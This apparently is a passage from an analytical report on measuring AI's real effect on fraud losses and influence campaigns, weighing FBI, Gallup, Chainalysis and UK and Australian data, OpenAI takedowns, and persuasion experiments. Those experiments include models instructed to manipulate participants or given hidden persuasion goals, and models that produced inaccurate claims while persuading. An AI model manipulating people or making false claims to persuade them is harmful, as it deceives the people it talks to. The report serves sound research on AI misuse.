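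INTERPOL (2026) announced in a press release that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods", but the full assessment calls this figure an estimate. Its footnote leads to Chainalysis, which, according to Burns Koven's testimony, compared scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had links to AI vendors with scams that had no visible link.

| Measure | Scams linked to AI vendors | Other scams | Ratio |
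|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The 4.5 figure compares revenue, not profit. Chainalysis did not subtract what the gangs spent on staff, software or laundering, so an operation could take in 4.5 times as much and keep a smaller share of it.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Large gangs buy more of everything, and their many transactions give analysts more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor. Burns Koven's other figures are strong evidence of this problem. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. It is hard to believe that a phishing kit multiplies a gang's income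 by 688, and much more likely that serious operations buy kits more often than small ones do.

A hypothetical example shows how large the income gap between gangs that buy AI tools and those that don't could be, even if AI had no effect on income. Suppose 100 large gangs take $5 million each and 900 small ones take $200,000 each, and half of the large gangs but only one in 20 of the small ones buy AI tools. The buyers would then average about $2.7 million and the others about $465,000, a ratio of almost six.

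The comparison also has an error in the other direction. Burns Koven notes that many scammers pay for AI through ordinary channels, which Chainalysis can't see. Some of the "other scams" must therefore use AI too, and if AI does raise revenue, including them makes its effect look smaller.

Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the rest. This is rough, because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams received many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven reads the figures as signs that AI both helps scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The number of payments fits the first reading, but these gangs would also receive more payments if they simply had more staff.

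Chainalysis could test the claim better by using its own records to compare each gang's revenue before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, with gangs that bought later as the comparison group. Even then, a gang might buy AI because it was already hiring and expanding, and its revenue would have risen anyway.

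## Reading fraud losses for the effect of AI

National loss totals cover far more victims than a comparison of individual gangs, but give much less detail about how each scam worked. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in its series to count AI-related complaints separately. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

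The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would cover a victim who suspected a cloned voice, but also one who lost money to a company that falsely claimed to trade shares with AI, even if the fraudsters used no AI.

### What the FBI counted

Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, or 71%. The table compares AI-linked losses with all losses for six types of fraud. The shares and rises are calculated from the FBI's figures.

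| Type | All losses, 2025 | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share | Rise in all losses since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | $2,078m |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | $276m |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | $670m |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | $257m |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% | $392m |
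| Employment | $363m | $13m | 3.5% | $99m |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | about $4,300m |

The FBI's full breakdown of AI-linked complaints lists more types than this, but they add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves about 8,900 complaints and $95 million without a type. The FBI doesn't explain the gap, though its breakdown of all complaints also has one.

Some of the smaller figures depend on very few cases. The $30 million for business email compromise comes from 135 complaints, so a single theft the size of Arup's would make up most of it. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the $893 million AI-linked total. AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists these scams first when it explains what that total includes.

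AI-linked complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, twice the average for other complaints. Most of this difference is because investment scams involve large losses and make up so much of the AI-linked group. Among investment scams alone, the averages are closer, at $145,000 for AI-linked complaints and $117,000 for the rest. AI may have made those scams more persuasive, leading victims to hand over more. But people who lose more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

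People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-linked losses, or 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses. They filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-linked ones, so either fraudsters use AI on them less often or they are less likely to suspect it.

### How much of the rise AI could explain

Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. If every AI-linked loss was new in 2025 and the FBI counted them all correctly, AI-linked scams would account for 21% of the rise. The labelled cases must account for less than that, because people were already losing money to AI-assisted scams in 2024, when the FBI had no label for them. If those losses were $450 million that year (an invented figure), the AI-linked increase would be about $440 million, or a tenth of the rise.

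The same calculation gives a ceiling of 30% for investment fraud but only 2% for government impersonation, where losses nearly doubled. A fluent letter or a convincing official voice would be useful in that kind of scam. So either something other than AI caused most of the increase, or most victims never noticed the AI.

For true losses to AI-assisted scams to equal the whole $4.3 billion rise, they would have to be 4.8 times the labelled amount, meaning victims recognised AI in about one of every five dollars lost to these scams. That is quite possible, because a translated message or a polished reply doesn't look like AI, and most volunteers in the week-long chat experiment identified the machine only once they knew there was one.

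Scammers' own accounts suggest that AI use is much more common than the FBI's figures for AI-related fraud indicate. All 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. It put 2025 losses from this fraud at $7.2 billion, eight times all the losses it labelled as AI-related. If those 34 people were typical of the industry, AI played some part in most of that $7.2 billion.

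The FBI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. It reports $632 million in AI-linked investment losses, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and says the gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if the other scams had used no AI. Evidence that victims miss AI has to come from other sources, such as the insiders or the experiments.

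### From AI-assisted losses to losses that AI caused

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams would not measure what AI caused, since many would have succeeded without AI. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year using human translators, then switches to a chatbot and steals $11 million. All $11 million now counts as AI-assisted, but AI caused only the extra $1 million.

To get from the FBI's label to an estimate of AI's effect on reported losses, an assessor needs three more numbers:

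AI-caused losses = labelled losses × (share labelled correctly ÷ share of AI-assisted losses that victims recognise) × share that AI caused

The last term is the share of AI-assisted losses that people would have avoided if the scammers had not had AI. Nobody has good figures for any of the three terms, and the estimate depends heavily on the guesses. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct. If AI caused a tenth of AI-assisted losses and victims recognise AI in a fifth of them, the estimate is about $400 million. If AI caused half and victims recognise it in a tenth, the estimate is about $4 billion.

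Neither estimate includes scams that nobody reported to the FBI. Surveys can help with those, because they reach victims who never filed a complaint.

### Gallup's $68 billion

Gallup asked 5,173 American adults whether anyone had deceived them into losing money during 2025 (*United States of Scams*, 2026). About 6% said yes, equivalent to 15.1 million people. They lost an average of $4,371 each, which multiplied by the number of victims gives a national loss of about $68 billion.

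The average depends heavily on a few large losses. When Gallup included scams against other household members, the median loss was only $500. The national total is therefore uncertain, with a plausible range of $33 billion to $114 billion. It also leaves out some losses, because each person described only the costliest scam in their household.

Victims told Gallup that 12% of the scams included AI or a deepfake, more than five times the 2.2% of FBI complaints with an AI label. But Gallup asked every victim about AI directly, while the FBI's label depends on whether a complaint mentions it. A direct question elicits reports from people who would not have raised AI themselves, and perhaps from some who are only guessing. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect.

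The 12% is a share of scams, not of money, so applying it to the $68 billion total gives the losses to AI-assisted scams, about $8 billion, only if those scams cost as much on average as the others. It also comes from just 472 households, or fewer than 60 scams with AI. If AI-assisted scams cost twice as much as the others on average, as in the FBI's data, they would account for 21% of losses, or about $15 billion. If they cost half as much, they would account for about $4 billion. The uncertainty in the national total widens this range to between $2 billion and $24 billion. These figures estimate what people lost to scams in which they noticed AI, not the losses AI caused.

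Gallup's data on reporting are more useful for interpreting official totals. Victims told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement about only 13% of scams. The reporting rate rose with the amount lost, from 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes another survey in which 15% of victims had told federal law enforcement.

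Official totals therefore capture a larger share of the money than of the victims. The $16 billion in fraud losses reported to the FTC for 2025 is about 24% of Gallup's $68 billion, although victims reported only 13% of scams. Both numbers are rough, and the FTC also receives reports through other organisations, but such a gap is to be expected when people mostly report large losses.

### The Consumer Federation's $148 billion

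An even larger estimate, $148.2 billion, comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). This advocacy group started from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives roughly 7.1, so the group multiplied the FBI's losses by 7.1:

$20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion

It also multiplied the $893 million in AI-linked losses by 7.1 and got $6.3 billion. These estimates contain no new evidence about AI, because multiplying both numbers by 7.1 leaves the AI share at the same 4.3% as in the FBI's data. An assessor who cites the FBI and the Consumer Federation as two sources that agree about AI is therefore counting the same FBI data twice.

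The multiplier is also questionable. The 14% is a share of victims, but the Consumer Federation applies it to dollars. If people report large losses more often, as Gallup found, the right multiplier for dollars is smaller. Gallup's total is only about four times the FTC's. But the 14% also counts anyone who reported a scam to the local police in 2017, even if the FBI's complaint centre never received a report, which makes the multiplier too small. The Consumer Federation calls its multiplier of 7.1 conservative because other studies found reporting rates of 4% or 5%.

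The group's estimate is compatible with Gallup's once both cover similar crimes. Its $148.2 billion total includes data breaches, ransomware and thefts from companies. Online fraud accounts for $125.6 billion of that, or about $104 billion without business email compromise, which is within Gallup's range of $33 billion to $114 billion. Because that range is so wide, the agreement is weak support for either estimate.

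The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) also wrongly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The FBI adds its AI label to complaints that it also classifies by crime type, so an AI-linked investment scam is already counted in the investment total. The $6.3 billion is therefore already part of the $148.2 billion.

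### Losses before ChatGPT

Another approach is to estimate what losses would have been without AI and subtract that from actual losses. The simplest estimate extends the trend from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Losses reported to the FBI were already rising fast by then, from about $1 billion in 2015 to $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022.

Growth has been slower since then. Losses rose by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, but by 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If they had kept growing by 57%, they would have reached almost $40 billion in 2025, compared with the actual figure of $20.9 billion. Attributing that difference to generative AI would imply that it had nearly halved fraud losses.

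A straight-line projection gives a different answer. Between 2020 and 2022 losses rose by about $3 billion a year, and three more years at that pace would have brought them to $19.5 billion. The actual figure is $1.4 billion higher, and someone could attribute the difference to AI. Both projections fit the earlier data, since two years of growth are too few to tell a line from a curve. Those years were also unusual because they included the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom.

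Fraud losses had already more than doubled in the two years before 2022, so the common argument that AI must have caused the doubling after 2022 doesn't hold.

### Britain and Australia

Fraudsters can use the same AI tools on victims in any rich country. If AI were the main influence on fraud losses, those losses should have risen in all of these countries at about the same time, but they didn't.

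| Year | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9bn | £583m | A$1.8bn |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | £485m | A$3.1bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | £460m | A$2.7bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | £484m | A$2.0bn |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | £576m | A$2.2bn |
| Change, 2022 to 2025 | +103% | +19% | −30% |

The British figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles data from banks and other payment firms. They cover authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The Australian figures come from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), which combines reports to five organisations and tries to remove duplicates. The American total is broader than either because it includes hacking and other crimes that don't require deceiving the victim. The totals therefore can't be compared between countries, but their trends are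 still informative.

Australian losses fell by almost a third after ChatGPT appeared, so something else outweighed whatever AI added there. AI may still have added to losses, which might have fallen by half without it. Britain and Australia also changed how banks and phone companies deal with scams while AI was improving, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

British losses to different types of scam have moved in opposite directions. In 2025, investment scams cost victims a record £221.5 million, up 40% in a year, and romance scams cost them a record £39.2 million, up 23%. Losses to fraudsters posing as the police or a bank fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, even though voice cloning was getting cheaper and better.

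UK Finance has an explanation for this that doesn't involve AI, though the pattern could also fit the view that AI helps most with long conversations. Account-name checks and payment warnings can catch money going to an impostor, but they do little when the victim has correctly identified the payee and believes in the investment. Victims of investment and romance scams may also take years to realise they were defrauded, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began earlier. British banks must now refund many victims, which gives people more reason to report. Because the totals include refunded money, better reporting would raise them.

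Loss totals can also hide an increase in attacks. In a foreword to the same publication, BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says its data from nine British institutions show 62% more scam attempts in 2025. Successful cases across the industry rose by only 7%. If the two figures cover roughly the same kinds of scam, which is uncertain, fraudsters made many more attempts for each success. AI could have contributed to many of those extra attempts without adding much to losses.

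In Australia, losses to investment scams and romance scams each fell by 11% in 2025, while both rose in Britain and the United States. The fall may partly reflect how organisations classified the scams. Losses outside the five largest categories grew by about A$290 million, more than twice the combined drop in investment and romance losses. The National Anti-Scam Centre also advises caution in comparing the two years, because one of its main sources of bank data changed what it provided.

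The overall decline since 2022 is harder to explain away. *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, from the ACCC, the consumer regulator that runs the National Anti-Scam Centre, puts it at 29.7%. After the small rise in 2025, losses seem to have started falling again. According to the centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*, losses reported to its Scamwatch service were 17% lower in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier, and losses reported to the police also fell. These falls came over a year in which AI models improved a great deal.

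### What evidence would identify AI's effect

The easiest gap to close is how often victims recognise AI. When police seize computers and phones from a scam operation, investigators can see which conversations used AI. They could then check how many of those victims mentioned AI in their complaints. If the complaints that mentioned it covered one-eighth of the money lost, the FBI's labelled losses would need to be multiplied by eight, after removing the false labels. This would give a much better count of AI-assisted losses, but it would not show how much of that money was lost because of AI.

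To estimate AI's effect on fraud losses, an assessor needs groups of people whom AI affected to different degrees. Language could be one way to define these groups, since insiders said translation was among their main uses of ChatGPT. People were once protected if they spoke a language that few scammers could write, and AI should have weakened that protection. English speakers had much less of this protection, so its loss should have affected them less.

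Suppose that in one country, losses per person rise from $10 to $18 among speakers of such a language and from $20 to $25 among English speakers (the numbers are invented). English speakers' losses grew by 25%. At the same rate, the other group's losses would have reached $12.50, so the remaining $5.50 per person is an estimate of what AI translation added. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Comparing groups within one country matters because they share the same banks and payment rules.

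The method works only if losses in the two groups were growing at similar rates before the AI tools arrived. It would also miss any harm AI did to both groups equally, so the $5.50 would probably underestimate AI's whole effect. The National Anti-Scam Centre reports that Australia's culturally and linguistically diverse communities have a higher median loss than average, but a single year's figures can't show whether AI widened the gap.

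Loss data could also test the earlier argument about the low cost of conversation. If AI makes it worthwhile to pursue people who are less likely to pay or have less to lose, there should be more victims and a smaller average loss. Complaints about investment scams in America rose by 52% in 2025, and the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,000, but that fall mostly reversed a jump from about $115,000 in 2023. In Britain, the average loss per investment case rose by 11% in 2025.

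Bans by AI companies could provide a more direct test. When a company cuts off a scam network, it knows the date and often many of the accounts involved. If investigators also know the network's cryptocurrency wallets, they could compare its income in the weeks before and after the ban with the income of similar networks that kept their access. A sharp drop would be good evidence that AI had increased the network's income. No drop would be harder to interpret, because the network might have quickly switched to another model.

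## Measuring what AI adds to influence campaigns

Unlike fraud, an influence campaign usually leaves no loss that someone can add up, so analysts tend to count what they can see, such as posts, followers and views. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that such figures are useful only if they help to estimate how people's behaviour differed from what it would probably have been without the campaign.

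An assessor can separate four quantities in an influence campaign. Output is how much material the campaign makes, and reach is how many people see it. Persuasion is how much the material changes what those people believe. Behaviour is what they then do differently, such as voting for someone else or not voting.

AI can increase a campaign's output without increasing its effect on people's behaviour. Suppose a propaganda site publishes 100 articles a week and has 5,000 weekly visitors, who read two articles each (the numbers are invented). AI then raises its output to 1,000 articles a week. If the same people visit and still read two each, the total number of articles read stays at 10,000. If the extra articles attract another 5,000 people through search engines, reach doubles while output rises tenfold. Many of the new visitors may already agree with the site, and some of those who change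 their minds may never vote.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Early forecasts were mostly about output and cost. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that language models would make campaigns easier to scale and might make expensive tactics, such as personalised content, cheaper. The models might also make campaigns harder to discover, because they write new text each time.

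The site DCWeekly.org later provided a real case. In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. Its operators had started using AI tools partway through the site's life. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 23,000 of its articles from before and after that change, and includes a survey experiment on how readers responded to articles from each period.

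ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that a Russian propaganda outlet doubled its output using AI, while its articles remained about as persuasive as before. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that readers also found the articles no less credible. This is throughput uplift with no clear capability uplift. The increase in output still matters because an outlet that doubled its output by hiring cheap writers might well have become less convincing.

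The comparison has no control group, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The site's backers could have given it more money or staff at about the same time. The experiment showed people articles, so it measured how much the articles persuaded those who read them, not how many readers the site had. Doubling the number of articles could have doubled the audience or added almost no readers.

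AI can also increase the number of campaigns. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such campaigns. A client who could never have built a propaganda outlet can then rent one. In that case, the right baseline is no campaign, and a study of one outlet's articles would miss the effect.

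Some propagandists don't hide their use of AI. For the interview study *Generative Propaganda*, researchers spoke to political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers in India, and to people who defend against propaganda in Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. Counting only undetected fakes would leave out this material, which may also change opinions.

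### Rating how far a campaign spreads

Reach is harder to observe than output because platforms publish little about who saw what. Many investigators use the Breakout Scale, which rates a campaign by where its material travels. Ben Nimmo proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (2020).

| Category | How far the campaign gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
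| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it beyond social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Investigators can apply the scale quickly using public evidence, which is its main attraction. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the breakout scale* describes it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. For the same reason, a high rating can't show that anybody changed their mind. The categories also only rank campaigns, so a Category 4 rating doesn't mean a campaign has twice the effect of one in Category 2.

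OpenAI used the scale in October 2026 to rate two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The Russian campaign was the first Category 5 campaign OpenAI had disrupted. Most campaigns it tracks rate only 1 or 2, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

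The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They appeared to control a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own original research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). PeaceData had used unwitting freelancers in a similar way in 2020.

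The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. In Ecuador, the group spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

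A denial is good evidence that officials thought a claim had spread, but weak evidence that people believed it. It may also spread the claim to people who had missed it. To find out whether the recording changed behaviour, someone would have to check, for example, whether people in La Paz stored more water than they would have because of the protests alone.

The Category 5 rating came from an incident that began in Peru. The operators reported using a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found a Peruvian news report of one such event (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament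 suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

On a literal reading of the scale, a school holding an event because of a fake email might count as "concrete action", which would make this a Category 6 campaign. Either rating covers the whole campaign, so it is little help in measuring what AI added. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content. In those reports, they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their claims of impact at face value.

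The Iranian campaign allows a more useful comparison because the same operators used AI for two kinds of material. They polished long articles about the US-Iran conflict, which they pitched to editors under seven invented names, and generated batches of social media comments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

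Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles, and one of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments received few likes, views or replies. Long articles and short comments differ in more than where they appear, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of where they were published. But the most likely reason for the difference is that the outlets, unlike the fake accounts, already had an audience.

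Even Category 4 can mean less than it seems to. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and publish without staff review. Johnson found that the campaign's articles often drew few comments or reactions. An outlet's follower count indicates how many people it might reach but doesn't measure how many read a particular article.

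AI probably added more to the Iranian campaign than to the Russian one. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who studies influence campaigns, told NPR that AI gave the Iranian operators authentic-sounding language that they would have struggled much more to produce a few years earlier. He said the Russians used it as a shortcut that helped get them caught. OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

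Of the 30 campaigns that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, because a campaign reaches Category 4 by getting into mainstream media. But audience figures also support it. One campaign used an AI newsreader to present videos on YouTube and TikTok under the brand "Newstop Africa". According to OpenAI (2025), its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

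### How far a conversation with AI changes opinions

Persuasion is the only effect that researchers have measured on a large scale under controlled conditions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to move them towards a chosen position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

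The strongest standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved average agreement by 11.8 points. That average could come from everyone moving a little, or from a minority moving a lot while the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 11.8% of people changed sides.

Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, an advantage of about three points. This implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points, so most of the effect did not depend on conversation, at least among people who read the whole message.

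The researchers gave the models different instructions to find out why some conversations worked better. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Personalisation therefore seems to matter much less in these conversations than in phishing, where an email has to give its recipient a reason to click.

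The models often got facts wrong. Across all the experiments, an AI checker rated 81% of their claims as accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, but that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

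When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive, so this trade-off doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. A more plausible explanation is that a model producing as many supporting claims as it can runs out of good ones. David Rand, a senior author of this paper and of the election study described next, says in AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out.

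People's opinions about candidates moved less than their opinions about individual issues, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model before the 2024 presidential election, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

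An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about ten points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for television-style political advertisements.

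Both sets of effects partly faded. About a third of the shift in the election study remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a longer follow-up and found much smaller lasting effects. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation would therefore do little a year before an election but could matter in the final week of a close race.

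### The AI's advantage over human persuaders

An influence campaign can already hire people to argue, so the 2026 experiments, which compared AI with human persuaders, are more useful for measuring uplift than experiments that compare AI with no persuasion. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

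The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

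Speed and volume seem to explain most of this advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

That result matters especially for covert campaigns, because a fake local resident who answered every message within a second with 300 words of statistics would soon look like a machine. To pass as human, the persona has to reply more slowly and with fewer statistics, which gives up much of the AI's advantage. Even so, a campaign could run as many of these personas as it wanted, each about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

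The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The money was real, but the amount was very small. When participants were offered another donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

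Changing someone's opinion may not be the best way to get them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were sometimes unrelated, and in which fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically. In the donation experiment, the AI argued specifically for giving and explained what the money would achieve. An assessor therefore can't use a ten-point change in opinion from one experiment to calculate how many votes would change.

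### How the subject changes the result

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured both opinions and actions and found patterns that differed by topic. Its nine experiments on public policy, finance and health involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The company uses these methods to test its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the model in this study.

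The researchers define manipulation as influence that gets round a person's ability to reason, for example by creating false urgency. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first read cards that favoured a particular choice. The second talked to an AI that had the hidden goal of promoting a choice but was instructed not to deceive. The third talked to an AI that was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics.

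People could then act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial. The table shows where AI made a statistically clear difference compared with the cards.

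| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Changed sides | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AIs did better | Both AIs did better | Both AIs did better (petition) | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both did better, the manipulative AI most | Both AIs did better | No clear difference (advice) | Both AIs did better |
| Health | The AI without manipulative instructions did worse | The manipulative AI did better | No clear difference (advice) | No clear difference |

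The cards were already one-sided, so the experiments measured what a conversation added to biased reading material. That is a sensible baseline for propaganda, because campaigns could publish leaflets and articles long before they had chatbots. On public policy, the conversation made people more willing to sign a petition than the cards alone did, but it had no clear effect on donations. Signing takes almost no effort or money, which may be why it was easier to influence.

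Manipulative tactics did not reliably help. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the AI with manipulative instructions contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other AI, but the two were about equally effective. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's answers is therefore a poor way to predict how many people it will influence.

Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a clear difference. But these tests combined people from different experimental conditions, so the differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country generally were to donate or change their answers. They are a good reason not to apply British results to India, but they don't establish that AI was more or less persuasive there.

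In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) notes that AI was least effective on health and that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The health participants were choosing between supplements that did not exist. Someone frightened about a real illness might respond very differently, but researchers could not ethically test this by trying to mislead them about it.

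### From a paid participant to a passing reader

People in all these experiments had agreed to take part and give their opinions, unlike someone scrolling through a feed, who can stop reading at any time. In the 2026 experiments on issues, half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. Few strangers on social media hold anyone's attention that long with a political argument.

The experiments also measured opinion right after the conversation, before participants could hear responses from friends, the news or the other side. Real voters hear many competing messages, and some may also come from AI. If both campaigns use equally persuasive systems, their effects may partly cancel out.

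A simple calculation shows how much attention matters (the numbers are invented). A campaign's posts reach a million people and move their average opinion by 0.05 points. An AI conversation moves opinion by 10 points, but only one person in 1,000 stays long enough to have one. Averaged over the million, the conversations produce a shift of

0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points

The dull posts therefore had five times the effect of the highly persuasive AI. The AI would match them only if one person in 200 held a full conversation with it.

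Experiments don't always exaggerate AI's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two exchanges in their 2025 studies, but people stayed for seven on average, so some may enjoy discussing politics with an AI. In the election study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A real target who thinks he is talking to a neighbour wouldn't have that warning. Messages from people we know can also be unusually effective, and a persona that has been friendly for months might gain some of that advantage.

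### Whether distribution limits propaganda

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that demand and distribution limit propaganda, so producing more of it changes little. People already have far more to read than they have time for. Those who want stories that flatter their side can find plenty without AI, and everyone else is unlikely to look for them.

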